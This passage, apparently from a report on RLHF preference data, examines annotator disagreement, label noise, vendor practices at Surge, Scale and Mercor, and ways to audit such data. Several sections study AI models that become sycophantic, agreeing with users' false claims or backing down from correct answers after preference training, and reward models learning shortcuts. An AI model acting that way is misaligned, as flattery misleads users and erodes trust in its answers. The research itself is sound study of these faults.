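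### Mistakes and real disagreements

*Beyond Consensus* (2026) sorts the causes of disagreement into the data, the task and the annotators. All three could affect the question about the neighbour. The prompt doesn't mention how hard she hit her head, the guidelines may not rank safety against warmth, and some annotators may not know what blood thinners do. Adding more annotators helps to cancel out random errors, such as a slip of the mouse, but it won't correct errors caused by misleading instructions that everyone follows.

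The design of the task alone can shift the results. Eckman and colleagues describe an experiment with five versions of a labelling task. Across the versions, the share of items marked as offensive ranged from 52% to 59%, and the share marked as hate speech ranged from 27% to 34%.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues studied why people disagree about chatbot answers, using HelpSteer2 and MultiPref, which has 10,000 pairs with four annotators each. After setting aside ties and slight preferences, they found that annotators favoured different answers in 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs and 39% of MultiPref pairs. They then sorted samples of these disagreements by cause, often assigning more than one. Length was the most common cause, contributing to 44% of the sampled disagreements in HelpSteer2 and 38% in MultiPref. Formatting, taste and vague prompts were also common. Errors in the answers, such as invented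 facts, contributed to 24% in HelpSteer2 and 14% in MultiPref.

This suggests most of the disagreements weren't careless mistakes. But the researchers assigned the causes themselves and only partly agreed with one another (kappas of 0.59 and 0.58). A disagreement about length could also come from a mistake, if one annotator didn't finish reading the longer answer.

They then tested how reward models handle disputed pairs. Ideally, a model should score two answers about the same when people split evenly between them. But the reward models favoured one answer about as strongly as they did when people agreed, even after training on every annotator's label. Giving an ordinary reward model individual labels is therefore not enough to make its scores reflect disagreement. A model that predicts a range of scores for each answer was better at telling disputed pairs from agreed ones.

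### How much do wrong labels hurt?

Rare, random labeling mistakes may have little effect on which answer wins. Suppose 73% of people prefer answer B, and a software fault reverses a quarter of the labels at random. B then wins 0.75 × 0.73 + 0.25 × 0.27 = 61.5% of the time, and the best-fitting gap between the two answers' scores falls from 0.99 to 0.47. Random reversals shrink the gap but don't change the winner as long as they affect fewer than half of the labels.

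In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model trained on the original labels scored 0.843 on RewardBench. Replacing 25% of the labels with random ones lowered the score to 0.804, and replacing 50% lowered it to 0.757. A random label is still right half the time, so about 12.5% and 25% of the labels were wrong. The models kept most of their accuracy at error rates that might lead a buyer to reject a delivery.

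Wu reversed some of the labels in HH-RLHF. With 10% reversed, a small reward model's accuracy dropped by 0.9 percentage points, which an ordinary quality check would probably miss. But the average gap between its scores for the better and worse answers shrank faster than its accuracy fell. Reversing about 16% of the labels halved this gap in the small model, while halving it in a larger model took about 33%.

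Wu then used the damaged reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers, and judged the picks with a model trained on the original labels. The more labels Wu had reversed, the less the selection helped. With 50% of the labels reversed, it was no better than picking at random, but the damaged model's scores for its picks kept rising as the number of answers grew. A developer watching only those scores would have thought the selection was working.

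The effect of labeling errors also depends on which pairs are mislabeled. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest gap between scores removed nearly all of the reward model's signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest gap preserved most of it. People are probably most likely to mislabel close pairs, which gold tasks leave out. Both of Wu's reward models were small by current standards, so the exact percentages may not hold for the models large developers use.

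Nobody has a reliable error rate for most real datasets. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates noise at 3.6% in HelpSteer, 39% in HH-RLHF and 48% in the Reddit comparisons of the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. The HH-RLHF estimate is close to measured rates of disagreement. Anthropic's researchers disagreed with their workers on about 37% of choices, and Wu's participants disagreed with the dataset's labels on 44%. Many of the estimated errors may therefore be real differences of opinion.

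Systematic errors can be worse than these random ones, and no agreement score would reveal them if every label has the same fault. Wu gives the example of UltraFeedback, where a scoring bug affected GPT-4's ratings. Correcting it changed the preferred answer in nearly half of all examples. People found the bug only months after the release, when they read the data by hand.

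## What can happen inside a vendor without the developer knowing?

In 2025, Business Insider found a spreadsheet that Surge AI had reportedly made for people working on Anthropic's Claude. It listed websites the workers could use and others they had to avoid, and it sat in a Google Drive folder that anyone could open. According to Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites*, the approved list had more than 120 sites, including Harvard, Bloomberg, the Mayo Clinic and the US National Institutes of Health. The banned list had more than 50, including The New York Times, The Wall Street Journal, Reddit, Stanford University and the academic publisher Wiley. Surge took the file offline after the leak. Anthropic told Business Insider that it did not know about the list, which Surge had reportedly drawn up on its own.

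According to Tom's Guide, the most likely reason for the bans is copyright or licensing. That explanation fits Reddit, which had recently sued Anthropic over its data, better than it fits a university.

How much the list affected Claude is unknown. Workers reportedly drew on the approved sites when they wrote prompts and answers for RLHF. For the question about the neighbour on blood thinners, the list would have done little harm, since the Mayo Clinic and the National Institutes of Health both publish medical advice. It could do more harm with news. If only The Wall Street Journal has covered a corporate scandal, a worker who obeys the list can't confirm an answer about it and may mark the answer down as unsupported, which would teach the model to avoid a true claim. This would matter only if many tasks depended on banned sites, workers followed the list, and Anthropic used the data in a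 model it released. Tom's Guide gives no evidence about any of these conditions.

The available evidence suggests that Anthropic did not know about the list, though that evidence is Anthropic's own statement. The statement is plausible because Anthropic's standard terms leave the supplier to instruct the workers. Anthropic can ask for information, but it would first have had to suspect that such a list existed. Anyone with the link could read instructions for Claude's annotators that Anthropic says it had never seen.

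Scale AI also ran projects for Google, Meta and xAI in public Google Docs, according to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, which summarises another Business Insider investigation. The reporters reviewed 85 documents, including at least seven confidential instruction manuals for Google's projects. Anyone with the link could edit some of the files, so a stranger could have changed a rule halfway through a project, though there is no sign that anyone did. Some files marked individual workers as "high quality" or as "cheating". Those ratings would help a customer decide which labels to trust, but Scale's standard delivery format has no field for them. Scale told Business Insider that it was investigating and had switched off public sharing. It is unclear whether the three customers knew about the open files or the worker ratings.

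### Spam and missing degrees

A more serious account of Scale's work for Google appeared in Inc. magazine in June 2025, based on internal documents and interviews with former workers. Landymore retells its main findings in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*. They concern Bulba Experts, a programme in which specialists were supposed to train Google's AI. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors flooded it with spam, the documents' term for gibberish, false information and reasoning written by GPT.

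A former queue manager at Remotasks, one of Scale's platforms for annotators, told Inc. that clients required certain degrees for some projects but that nobody checked whether workers had them. The manager also recalled that the team assigning contributors had sent over 800 spammers at once, and that they spammed every task. Scale paid many of them, according to former contractors, because it couldn't catch them all. Some of those it caught came back by using a VPN to hide their location.

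Scale replied that the story was full of inaccuracies, and that its checks remove spam before customers receive the data. The documents and the reply could both be largely right, because the documents describe the work before those checks and the reply describes it afterward. Suppose 30 of every 100 submissions are spam, and the checks catch 27 of them and pass all the honest work. Google then receives 73 submissions, of which 3, or about 4%, are spam. If the checks catch only half the spam, the share rises to about 18%. The published accounts don't include the real figures. The spam that gets through will also tend to be the most convincing, which makes it harder for the customer to spot.

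The reply also doesn't address the point about degrees. A spam filter won't catch someone who writes fluent, careful English but lacks the physics degree Google asked for.

Scale's attempts to fix the problem may also have changed the data. Memos and guidelines called for turning away or removing contributors from particular countries, including Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya and Venezuela. This probably removed some spam, but it also removed honest people and changed whose preferences the data recorded. If the excluded people had different tastes from those who stayed, the labels would shift partway through the project, as they do when a vendor changes the mix of groups A and B. The exclusions can't have been a lasting, company-wide rule, since Scale later supplied many Egyptian annotators for Nvidia's HelpSteer3.

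Landymore doesn't report what Google knew, so we can't tell whether Google was unaware of these facts or ignored them. Google stopped working with Scale in June 2025, just after Meta bought 49% of the company for about $14 billion. OpenAI was ending its work with Scale at about the same time, according to Metz's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (2025). Neither company would want a vendor nearly half owned by a competitor to see what it was training its models to do. That alone could explain why they left, so the departures are poor evidence about the quality of the data.

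Meta's own researchers provide slightly better evidence. Analytics Insight's *Meta's Scale AI Investment Faces Setbacks Despite Mark Zuckerberg's AI Ambitions*, citing the news site TechCrunch, reports that in the months after the deal some of them had concerns about the quality of Scale's labelling and preferred to work with Surge and Mercor. Meta denied to TechCrunch that there was a quality problem. But a researcher who sees that a batch doesn't improve the model still has to guess why, since the annotators may have been unqualified, the prompts too easy or the guidelines vague. The complaints don't show that anybody at Meta knew about spam or unchecked degrees.

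### Experts on the books

Vendors advertise their workers' credentials. 凤凰网 reports that Scale claims more than 700,000 people with degrees, and that Surge mentions Supreme Court litigators and musicians with platinum records. These claims may be true and still mislead a buyer, because they describe who is available, not who judged a particular pair of answers. A vendor could truthfully advertise that 60% of its registered annotators have advanced degrees even if those people do only 10% of the tasks on a project.

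casilli.fr's *The Meta-Scale AI Partnership*, an essay on the website of the sociologist Antonio Casilli, accuses Scale of something like this on a large scale. It cites a year-long investigation by Africa Uncensored, a Kenyan media outlet, which found that thousands of highly qualified people recruited as "AI tutors" sat idle for months while others did the work for minimal pay. Casilli concludes that the degrees were window dressing for investors, and that Scale deliberately gave people work that didn't match their skills in order to justify paying them little.

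The motive is hard to establish from outside. Vendors also have an innocent reason to recruit more experts than they need, because projects start and stop at short notice. But the motive makes no difference to a developer that wanted experts. A biologist with a PhD gave CWA, an American trade union, a similar account. The employer had looked for experts in specific areas of biology, but apart from one task, those experts did the same work as people without advanced degrees. There is no evidence in either case of what the customer knew.

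### Annotators who use AI

The best-known estimate of how often annotators let AI do their work is now old. In 2023, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk summarise research abstracts. They used keystroke data and a text classifier to estimate that 33–46% of the workers had used a language model. The sample was small, and summarising is a tedious task that chatbots do well. Workers who only have to click on the better of two answers gain less from a chatbot, so the rate for preference data could be quite different. The written parts, such as prompts, justifications and rubrics, are probably most at risk.

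Recent evidence comes from testimony and includes no measured rates. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, some of which employ more than 10,000 people. Two said that people had lost their jobs for using AI. One said it happened "all the time", and that in a group of thousands there were "tons" who had been caught. Even an exact count of dismissals would be hard to interpret, because it would depend on how carefully reviewers look as well as on how many people cheat. The contractors are also unlikely to be typical, because 404 Media, which published the article, invites people who do this work to contact the reporter, and those with a story to tell are more likely to do so.

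An internal document from one project sets strict rules for how reviewers catch AI use. They may not run detection software, because it is unreliable, or use AI themselves, including Grammarly and automatic translation. They should judge the overall pattern of someone's work, looking for repeated words, typical AI punctuation and tasks finished very quickly. They should never tell the person what made them suspicious, since this would make cheating easier to hide. The ban on detection software is a change from the Bulba Experts programme, whose supervisors were advised to check entries with a detector called ZeroGPT.

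Those signs mostly catch careless cheats. A retail expert in the feature *You Could Be Next* described a more thorough method. Mercor had hired her to write requests that would make a model fail, and the time limit for each task fell from 8 hours to 5 and then to 3.5. She turned off the software that monitored her computer and asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to change her request so that they couldn't answer it. Then she asked another chatbot whether the result sounded like AI and, if it did, had it rewritten to sound more human. To Mercor, the task would look like human writing finished on time. The developer wanted requests based on a retail expert's knowledge of where models go wrong, but hers were based partly on chatbots' guesses about their own weaknesses.

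Mercor, which employed two of Cox's sources, replied that its contracts strictly prohibit the use of language models, that it invests heavily in detecting them, and that it immediately removes anyone it catches. It didn't mention the work those people had already submitted. Suppose an annotator uses a language model for 400 comparisons before a reviewer notices. Removing the annotator protects the next batch, but the customer may already have trained on those 400, and without worker ID numbers it couldn't tell which comparisons they were.

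OpenAI very probably knows that some of its contractors use AI, since the written rules for its projects cover AI use. We can't show whether it knows which labels are affected. Unlike Anthropic in the Surge case, it may know about the general problem and still be unable to correct a particular dataset.

A fourth contractor, who had worked on models for several companies, told Cox that they sometimes chose answers at random and sometimes picked the worst one to sabotage the training. The contractor doubted that this made much difference among hundreds of other raters. That is a fair guess if everyone contributes equally, since one saboteur among 1,000 raters would spoil 0.1% of the labels. But in Anthropic's early project, about 20 people made roughly 80% of the choices, so one of them could have spoiled about 4%. Gold tasks should expose a rater who always picks the worst answer, unless the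 rater recognises those tasks and answers them honestly.

### Short deadlines and thin training

Annotators' working conditions can affect the data, even though most annotators aren't trying to cheat or do harm. CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States between April and July 2025, and interviewed 15 of them. Of the survey respondents, 36% said the standards for keeping their job were very unclear, and 14% found them completely clear. About 83% said that at least once a month they received tasks they weren't adequately trained for, including 20% who said it happened several times a day. Over two thirds had to meet an average time per task, and more than half of that group said the time was often too short to do the work accurately.

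The survey is good evidence that these conditions exist at several vendors, but its percentages are weak evidence of how common they are. The organisers tested the questionnaire on members of the Alphabet Workers Union, then posted it on social media and shared it through workers' networks, so people with complaints were more likely to see it and to answer. The respondents worked for 28 vendors and did a wide range of jobs, from rating search results to writing content, and many never compared two chatbot answers. Nobody checked their labels, so the survey can't show how many were wrong.

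The interviews are more useful for understanding how working conditions could affect a label. A former worker on Scale's Outlier platform had five minutes to read an essay-length text, grade it and write feedback. At a typical speed of 240 words a minute, reading two 800-word answers alone takes nearly seven minutes. An annotator with five minutes to compare them would have to skim, and would probably judge them by their length, formatting and opening lines.

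Pay can add to the pressure. A Telus worker said that on some tasks the company pays only for the estimated time. Another Telus worker earned $14 an hour. At that rate, someone who spends ten minutes on a task but is paid for five earns $7 an hour. Workers can instead pass the task on, and more than 60% of those surveyed said they sometimes skipped or escalated tasks because the time was too short. If workers skip long, difficult items, the dataset ends up with fewer of them, or those items go to the workers who care least about accuracy.

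Some workers described quality checks that miss the difficult cases. A Telus worker said that the training for weekly test tasks covered only ordinary items, although the real work included complicated ones. At Outlier, a reviewer who knew less about business marked down a business specialist's answer. When the specialist appealed, managers suggested producing more good work to bring up the average, which would repair the specialist's score but leave the reviewer's mistake in the data.

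Instructions also changed while people were working. A fact checker in Florida had seen three or four revisions in quick succession. Such frequent revisions make it harder to tell which version of the instructions a label followed. The fact checker also guessed that poor instructions cause 75% of all unusable work.

It is unclear whether developers know about this. They may set some of the time limits themselves, or vendors may set them to win contracts. A contractor on Google projects remembered that the person in charge of the rating work told staff to get their times down or lose their jobs, because the company hadn't yet secured the project.

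In one case, the developer knew because it made the decision. Google used to encourage the people who rated Gemini's answers to skip specialised content if they lacked the expertise to judge it. In late 2024, according to CWA, it began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. Someone who had never heard of blood thinners would have skipped the question about the neighbour under the old guidance. After the change, the vendor would be following Google's instructions if that person rated the answers' tone and clarity, on which the warmer and more dangerous answer does better.

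### When the vendor doesn't know either

Mercor's monitoring software, Insightful, records working time to the second and may dock pay for time it counts as unproductive. A television writer whom *You Could Be Next* calls Chris was afraid of losing his place on a project for being slow. He turned the software off while he read the instructions, and when he ran over the time limit, he stopped the timer and finished the task unpaid, so Mercor's record understated his hours. If many people do this, a manager could conclude from the recorded times that the tasks are easy and shorten the limit again. Mercor could not learn the real time from that record, and neither could a customer it shared the record with.

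The data also doesn't show how tired the annotators were. One Sunday evening, Mercor invited a writer called Katya to an onboarding call that started 45 minutes later. She accepted, and worked until she could no longer stay awake. On another evening, when new tasks arrived at 7 p.m., workers asked whether they would get to sleep that night, then exchanged tips for staying awake, according to a passage from the English version quoted by Almost Social (2026). Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes other annotators who do this work after a full day at another job. A vendor could limit the length of shifts on its own platform, but it can't see how many hours people have already worked elsewhere.

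Most of the workers quoted in *You Could Be Next* asked for false names because they feared retaliation. Nearly all those interviewed said projects became more demanding as they went on, while time limits got shorter and pay fell. These accounts support what the survey reported about time pressure, but interviews can't show what share of Mercor's workers turn off their timers.

Vendors could respond by watching workers more closely, and some already do. Scale's Outlier now uses identity checks and screen monitoring, which might have stopped some of the returning spammers in the Bulba programme. But in October 2026 the privacy group noyb filed five complaints about Outlier in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria, according to *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026). Scale rejected the allegations, saying it discloses its practices and contributors agree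 to them. Regulators have not found any wrongdoing. More surveillance would give vendors more evidence about how people made each label, but the developer would benefit only if the vendor passed it on.

An annotator who notices a problem usually can't tell the developer directly. Mercor doesn't tell its workers the client's name, and their contracts forbid them to share it, even with colleagues, if they find out. On one project, Katya, a Mercor annotator, judged whether a chatbot had the right tone in conversations with users who seemed to be Malaysian and Vietnamese people practising their English. A company building a language tutor might want the chatbot to correct every mistake, while one building a companion might want it to ignore most of them. If the guidelines didn't settle this, she could ask only Mercor's managers, and the developer would learn of the question only if they passed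 it on.

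## Can a developer recover the missing information from the data?

A developer that never hears from the annotators still has their choices, often tens of thousands of them, and these can partly make up for the missing information. Developers have useful tools for measuring which qualities the annotators favored and for checking whether a model trained on their choices improves. If both results are good, a developer may not care who the annotators were or how fast they worked.

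### Measuring what the choices reward

The simplest tool is a regression on a list of qualities. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF on 23 qualities, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. Each quality scores +1 if the first answer has more of it, −1 if the second does, and 0 if they don't differ. The regression then looks for the weights that best fit the annotators' choices:

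P(first answer preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sum of weight × score)))

Suppose warmth has a weight of 0.24 and accuracy a weight of 0.10. For the question about the neighbour on blood thinners, answer B is warmer and answer A is more accurate, so B's total is 0.24 minus 0.10, or 0.14, which gives it about a 53% chance of winning. With warmth alone, B's chance would be 56%, which is about the largest effect Sharma and colleagues found for any single quality. Together, the 23 weights correctly predicted 71.3% of choices not used to fit the regression, compared with about 72% for a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer won, although being truthful also improved an answer's chances.

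Agreeing with the user is a fault only when the user is wrong, so *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used an AI grader that judged the user's claim as well as the answers. In HH-RLHF, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected one in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points for Chatbot Arena (now LMArena), a website where the public votes on chatbot answers, and 1.5 points for Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators in five countries.

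The gap can differ greatly between datasets, which the averages don't show. When users made valid factual claims, it was about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. When users were wrong about a moral or personal matter, it was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF but 23.4 in Chatbot Arena. The grader matched people's judgments on about 92% of test items. Its random errors would mostly shrink these gaps, but if it tended to misclassify a warm tone as agreement, it could inflate them.

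A reward model can learn the wrong thing even from answers that were right to agree with the user. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) describes how a model can learn to reward agreement itself if most of the preferred answers in its training data happen to agree with the user. The model then misjudges new cases in which the better answer disagrees.

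### Finding qualities nobody listed

A regression of this kind can test only the qualities that somebody thought to include. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to propose them instead. The model reads each pair with its label and suggests principles that could explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". Software groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. The language model then applies each remaining principle to the pairs, and the researchers keep a short list of those that best reproduce the annotators' choices, which they call a constitution.

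To test the method, they reversed every label in AlpacaEval, a set of 648 human comparisons. Without a constitution, GPT-4o matched 34% of the reversed labels. With a constitution derived from half of the pairs, it matched 61% in the other half. The constitution clearly captured some information about the reversed preferences, but GPT-4o still gave the wrong answer for 39% of the pairs in that half.

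Some of the principles that Findeis and colleagues found in ordinary datasets look like biases. In AlpacaEval, a preference for numbered lists predicted the winner 73% of the time. But it applied to only 12% of the pairs, or about 80, so the true figure could be from about 64% to 83%. Findeis and colleagues also warn that different sets of principles may explain the same choices equally well. For example, if the longer answer is always the more complete one, nobody can tell from the choices whether the annotators wanted length or completeness.

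Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, start from the differences between the answers. Their method has three steps:

1. Software turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one list from the other. A small neural network, called a sparse autoencoder, learns to describe these differences with 32 features, of which about four apply to any one pair.
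2. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes it in words. A second model uses that description to label up to 300 other pairs, and the researchers drop the feature if the labels don't match it well enough.
3. A regression estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, after accounting for length.

Researchers applied the method to seven datasets. On LMArena, refusing a request lowered an answer's win rate by 31 percentage points, and the refused requests were often harmful. In HH-RLHF, complying with violent or illegal requests lowered the win rate by 14 points. A developer that merged the two datasets would be training its model on conflicting preferences about refusals. HH-RLHF annotators also disliked answers that expressed uncertainty, which could teach a model to sound confident when it shouldn't.

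Movva and colleagues tested the features by using them to predict the annotators' choices. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1, the features averaged 0.672, while a reward model fine-tuned on the same data averaged 0.766. They also compared the features with reasons that some Community Alignment annotators wrote. At least one of the four active features matched the reason in 60% of cases, compared with 33% for four random inactive features. Three outside researchers rated 41 of 47 predictive features as helpful.

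Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as those in mathematics and coding, partly because the lists of numbers are unlikely to show whether an answer is right. For the neighbour's question, their method might reveal that annotators prefer reassuring answers, but not that the reassurance was medically wrong.

A developer also can't tell from the preference data alone why a feature wins or loses. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasised sustainability did worse by 34 points, although 75% of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. After reading examples, the researchers concluded that sustainability wasn't relevant to those questions. Knowing the annotators' politics helped them rule out the obvious explanation that the annotators didn't care about the environment, which a buyer without that information might have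 accepted.

### Training with and without a batch

A developer can also skip the explanations and measure the data's effect directly. In an ablation, it trains two copies of a model that differ only in whether they include a batch of data, then compares them. Large Chinese developers now do this for each vendor and permanently drop those whose data doesn't help, according to Huxiu (虎嗅网). But the batch has to be representative. In the subcontracted order where workers labelled only the first 5% carefully, an ablation on an early sample would have tested only the carefully labelled data.

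Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) report an unusually thorough investigation of this kind in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They studied OLMo 3, an open model whose makers publish its training data and the versions of the model from each stage of training. They asked the 7-billion-parameter model factual questions, then told it that its correct answers were wrong. It backed down 12% of the time before preference training and 32% of the time afterwards.

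The 260,000 preference pairs showed no obvious cause of the model's sycophancy. Only 11 conversations included a factual correction by the user, and none of them showed the model wrongly giving in. Preferred answers were no more agreeable than rejected ones on average. When exactly one of the two answers accepted a user's false claim, that answer was preferred only 10.6% of the time. From these measurements, a developer would have expected the data to make the model less sycophantic. The researchers also used a method that had worked for another fault to find the 60,000 pairs that looked most responsible. Removing those pairs left the model just as sycophantic.

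The researchers had already found a better clue in an ablation. About half of the pairs had a preferred answer from a large model, Qwen3-32B, and a rejected answer from a much smaller one, Qwen3-0.6B. Training on these pairs alone made OLMo even more sycophantic than training on the full dataset. Training on the half that GPT-4.1 had judged had less than half the effect.

They then had other models write the answers and trained 15 new versions of OLMo. OLMo became more sycophantic the more sycophantic the model that wrote the preferred answers was compared with the one that wrote the rejected answers. This comparison accounted for 76% of the variation in sycophancy between versions. Qwen3-32B gave in to users 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. When the researchers reversed the labels on the original pairs, so that Qwen3-0.6B's answers were always the preferred ones, OLMo gave in only 0.6%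 of the time.

The missing information was therefore which model wrote each answer. Blank and colleagues wanted to run the same calculation on the original data for Tülu 3, another open model, but couldn't because that dataset doesn't identify the model behind each answer. Scale's standard format has an optional field for this information.

A developer who tested vendors' batches by leaving out one at a time could have missed this problem. About 75,000 of the 125,000 Qwen pairs were enough to produce the full effect. If a vendor had delivered the pairs in five batches of 25,000, leaving out any one batch would still leave 100,000 pairs, so the model would stay as sycophantic as before and every batch would look harmless.

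The choice of test matters too. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) also tested a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model and found that preference training raised its scores by only 2 to 4 points on three other tests of sycophancy. Across three families of models, preference training increased sycophancy in four of nine comparisons, and most of the sycophancy was already present after the earlier stage of training on example answers. A developer that tests only its finished model could easily blame a vendor for a fault the model had before preference training.

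### Checking the annotators' work

Relabelling a sample is the most direct check on the labels. A developer could have doctors judge 200 medical pairs from each of two batches. If the doctors agree with 70% of the labels in the first batch and 60% in the second, the second batch is probably worse, since the margin of error on the 10-point drop is about 9 points. The doctors can also correct the label for the neighbour's question without knowing anything about the original annotator, but they can't tell whether that annotator lacked medical knowledge, ran out of time or followed a guideline that put warmth first.

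A developer can save effort by checking only the most suspicious pairs. Movva and colleagues took the 1,000 LMArena pairs in which the feature for refusals was strongest and reversed their labels automatically. A reward model trained on the corrected data chose the safe answer in 46.2% of safety tests, up from 8.9%, with no clear loss elsewhere. Guessing would score 25%. They needed no information about the voters, but they had to decide that the voters' choices were unsuitable for training, which is a judgment about whose preferences the model should follow.

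Timing can expose some careless work. Choosing between two 400-word answers in 20 seconds is suspicious, but taking five minutes doesn't show that the annotator was careful, because they may have spent most of that time on something else. The check also needs actual working times, which Scale's standard timestamps don't provide.

Software can flag justifications that seem to be written by AI, but the share of flags that are wrong depends on how common AI use is. Suppose a detector catches 80% of AI-written justifications and wrongly flags 5% of those written by people. If AI wrote 10% of 10,000 justifications, the detector flags 800 of them and 450 written by people, so 36% of the flags are wrong. If AI wrote only 2%, it flags 160 of them and 490 written by people, so 75% of the flags are wrong. Nobody has a recent measurement of how many annotators use AI, so a buyer can't tell what share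 of the flags are wrong.

Annotators who ask a chatbot which answer is better and then click that answer leave no text to check. The developer could look for people who nearly always agree with a particular chatbot, but honest annotators often agree with chatbots too. GPT-4o matched 34% of the reversed AlpacaEval labels, which implies a match of about 66% with the originals. An annotator who agreed with GPT-4o 66% of the time would therefore look normal, but 98% agreement would deserve a closer look. To measure each annotator's agreement, the developer needs to know which choices came from the same person.

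### Why merged labels can't identify the cause

Suppose a developer finds that the shorter answer wins in 65% of pairs. The earlier mixture of groups A and B would produce this figure, but so would many other combinations of people, instructions and errors. For example, if everyone prefers the shorter answer 80% of the time and a software bug reverses a quarter of the labels, the shorter answer wins 0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 65% of the time.

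Cai and Li give a formula for the case where some people don't pay attention:

P(picks the shorter answer) = 1/2 + η × (μ − 1/2)

Here μ is how often a fully attentive person would pick the shorter answer, and η measures attention, from 0 for someone who flips a coin to 1 for someone who always judges carefully. (Cai and Li use the formula for choices between two models, but it works the same way for length.) The result is 65% if μ is 0.65 and η is 1, if μ is 0.8 and η is 0.5, or if μ is 1 and η is 0.3. The annotators could be careful people with a mild preference or careless people who always want the shorter answer when they do read. With a million more labels, the developer could estimate the 65% more precisely, but neither explanation would become more likely.

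Cai and Li avoid this problem by estimating μ separately. Two different models write the answers, and engineers or language experts label a few dozen pairs to estimate μ, how often the stronger model should win. The developer can then estimate each person's attention, η, from how often they pick that model. If μ is 0.8 and someone picks the stronger model 65% of the time, their η is 0.5.

This needs an identifier for each person, and the result can be rough. With 50 expert labels, a measured μ of 0.8 could mean a true value from about 0.69 to 0.91, which puts the person's η between 0.37 and 0.79. In the version Cai and Li analyse most fully, μ is the same for everyone, so a careful person who likes the weaker model's style would look inattentive.

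### Which extra fields would help

Individual labels without annotator identifiers aren't enough to tell whether annotators all have the same preferences or belong to groups with different ones. Suppose the vendor picks three annotators at random for each pair. If every annotator has the same 65% chance of choosing the shorter answer, all three agree on about 32% of pairs (0.65³ + 0.35³). The rate is the same if they come from groups A and B in the 70/30 mix, because each randomly chosen annotator still has a 65% chance of choosing the shorter answer.

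If the data includes an identifier for each annotator, the buyer can tell these cases apart by calculating each person's own rate. The table compares four explanations of the same 65%, on the assumption that attentive annotators have settled opinions about each pair and that nobody remembers their earlier choice when a pair comes up again.

| Explanation | Each annotator's rate of picking the shorter answer | Same choice when a pair is repeated | Rate under the old and new guidelines |
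|---|---|---|---|
| Group A picks it 80% of the time and group B 30% | Near 80% or near 30% | Nearly always | 65% under both |
| The shorter answer is better in 65% of pairs, and everyone sees this | Near 65% | Nearly always | 65% under both |
| Everyone prefers shorter answers but guesses 70% of the time | Near 65% | About 55% | 65% under both |
| A new guideline halfway through made everyone favour longer answers more often | Near 65% over the whole project | Nearly always, under the same guideline | 80%, then 50% |

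With 100 choices per person, each rate has a margin of error of about 9 points, which is small enough to tell groups A and B apart. Real projects may combine several of these causes, which would make the patterns less clear.

The Community Alignment dataset includes annotator identifiers, which Movva and colleagues used to find preferences that vary between people. Most annotators preferred bulleted lists to paragraphs, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Without the identifiers, this minority would only have made the preference for lists look weaker. The researchers also used the identifiers to adjust their predictions to each person's taste, which slightly improved the predictions.

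The guideline version is most useful together with the annotator identifier. If the vendor replaces half its annotators in the week the guidelines change, a developer can't tell from the dates alone which change lowered the rate from 80% to 50%, but it can check the annotators who worked under both versions. The guidelines are the more likely cause if those annotators' rates fell, and the new annotators are if the rates stayed the same. For stronger evidence, the developer can randomly assign pairs to the two versions and have the same annotators label both sets.

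A buyer has to ask for some of this information before the work starts. After the work is done, the vendor may still be able to add identifiers and guideline dates from its own logs, though Anthropic's standard terms require suppliers to keep access logs for only 90 days. Repeated pairs are harder to add because the vendor would have to find the same annotators and pay them to judge the pairs again.

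## What documentation has been proposed for annotated data?

A buyer can ask in advance only for facts it knows it will need. Since 2018, researchers have published lists of such facts, mostly for people who release datasets to the public. The older lists cover annotated data in general, while some newer ones cover preference data and labels from AI models.

### Data statements, datasheets and data cards

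Bender and Friedman (2018), in *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, cite surveys of two language technology conferences in which 33–81% of papers didn't even name the language they studied, which always appeared to be English. They propose that every language dataset have a data statement giving the annotators' age, gender, race or ethnicity, native language, socioeconomic status and relevant training, and the same details for whoever wrote the annotation guidelines. When a developer buys data from a vendor, the developer's own staff may have written the guidelines, and their influence on the labels is easy to forget.

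One of Bender and Friedman's examples describes about 19,000 tweets labeled for hate speech. The researcher who collected some of the labels chose expert annotators based on their attitudes to intersectional feminism. Someone who assumed the labels reflected the average person's opinion would misread the data, but would see nothing unusual in the labels.

*A Guide for Writing Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (Bender, Friedman and McMillan-Major, 2021) adds the number of annotators, their pay, agreement scores, known errors and a link to the guidelines. Writers must also state what they don't know. The guide suggests having an outsider interview the team to find out how much detail readers need.

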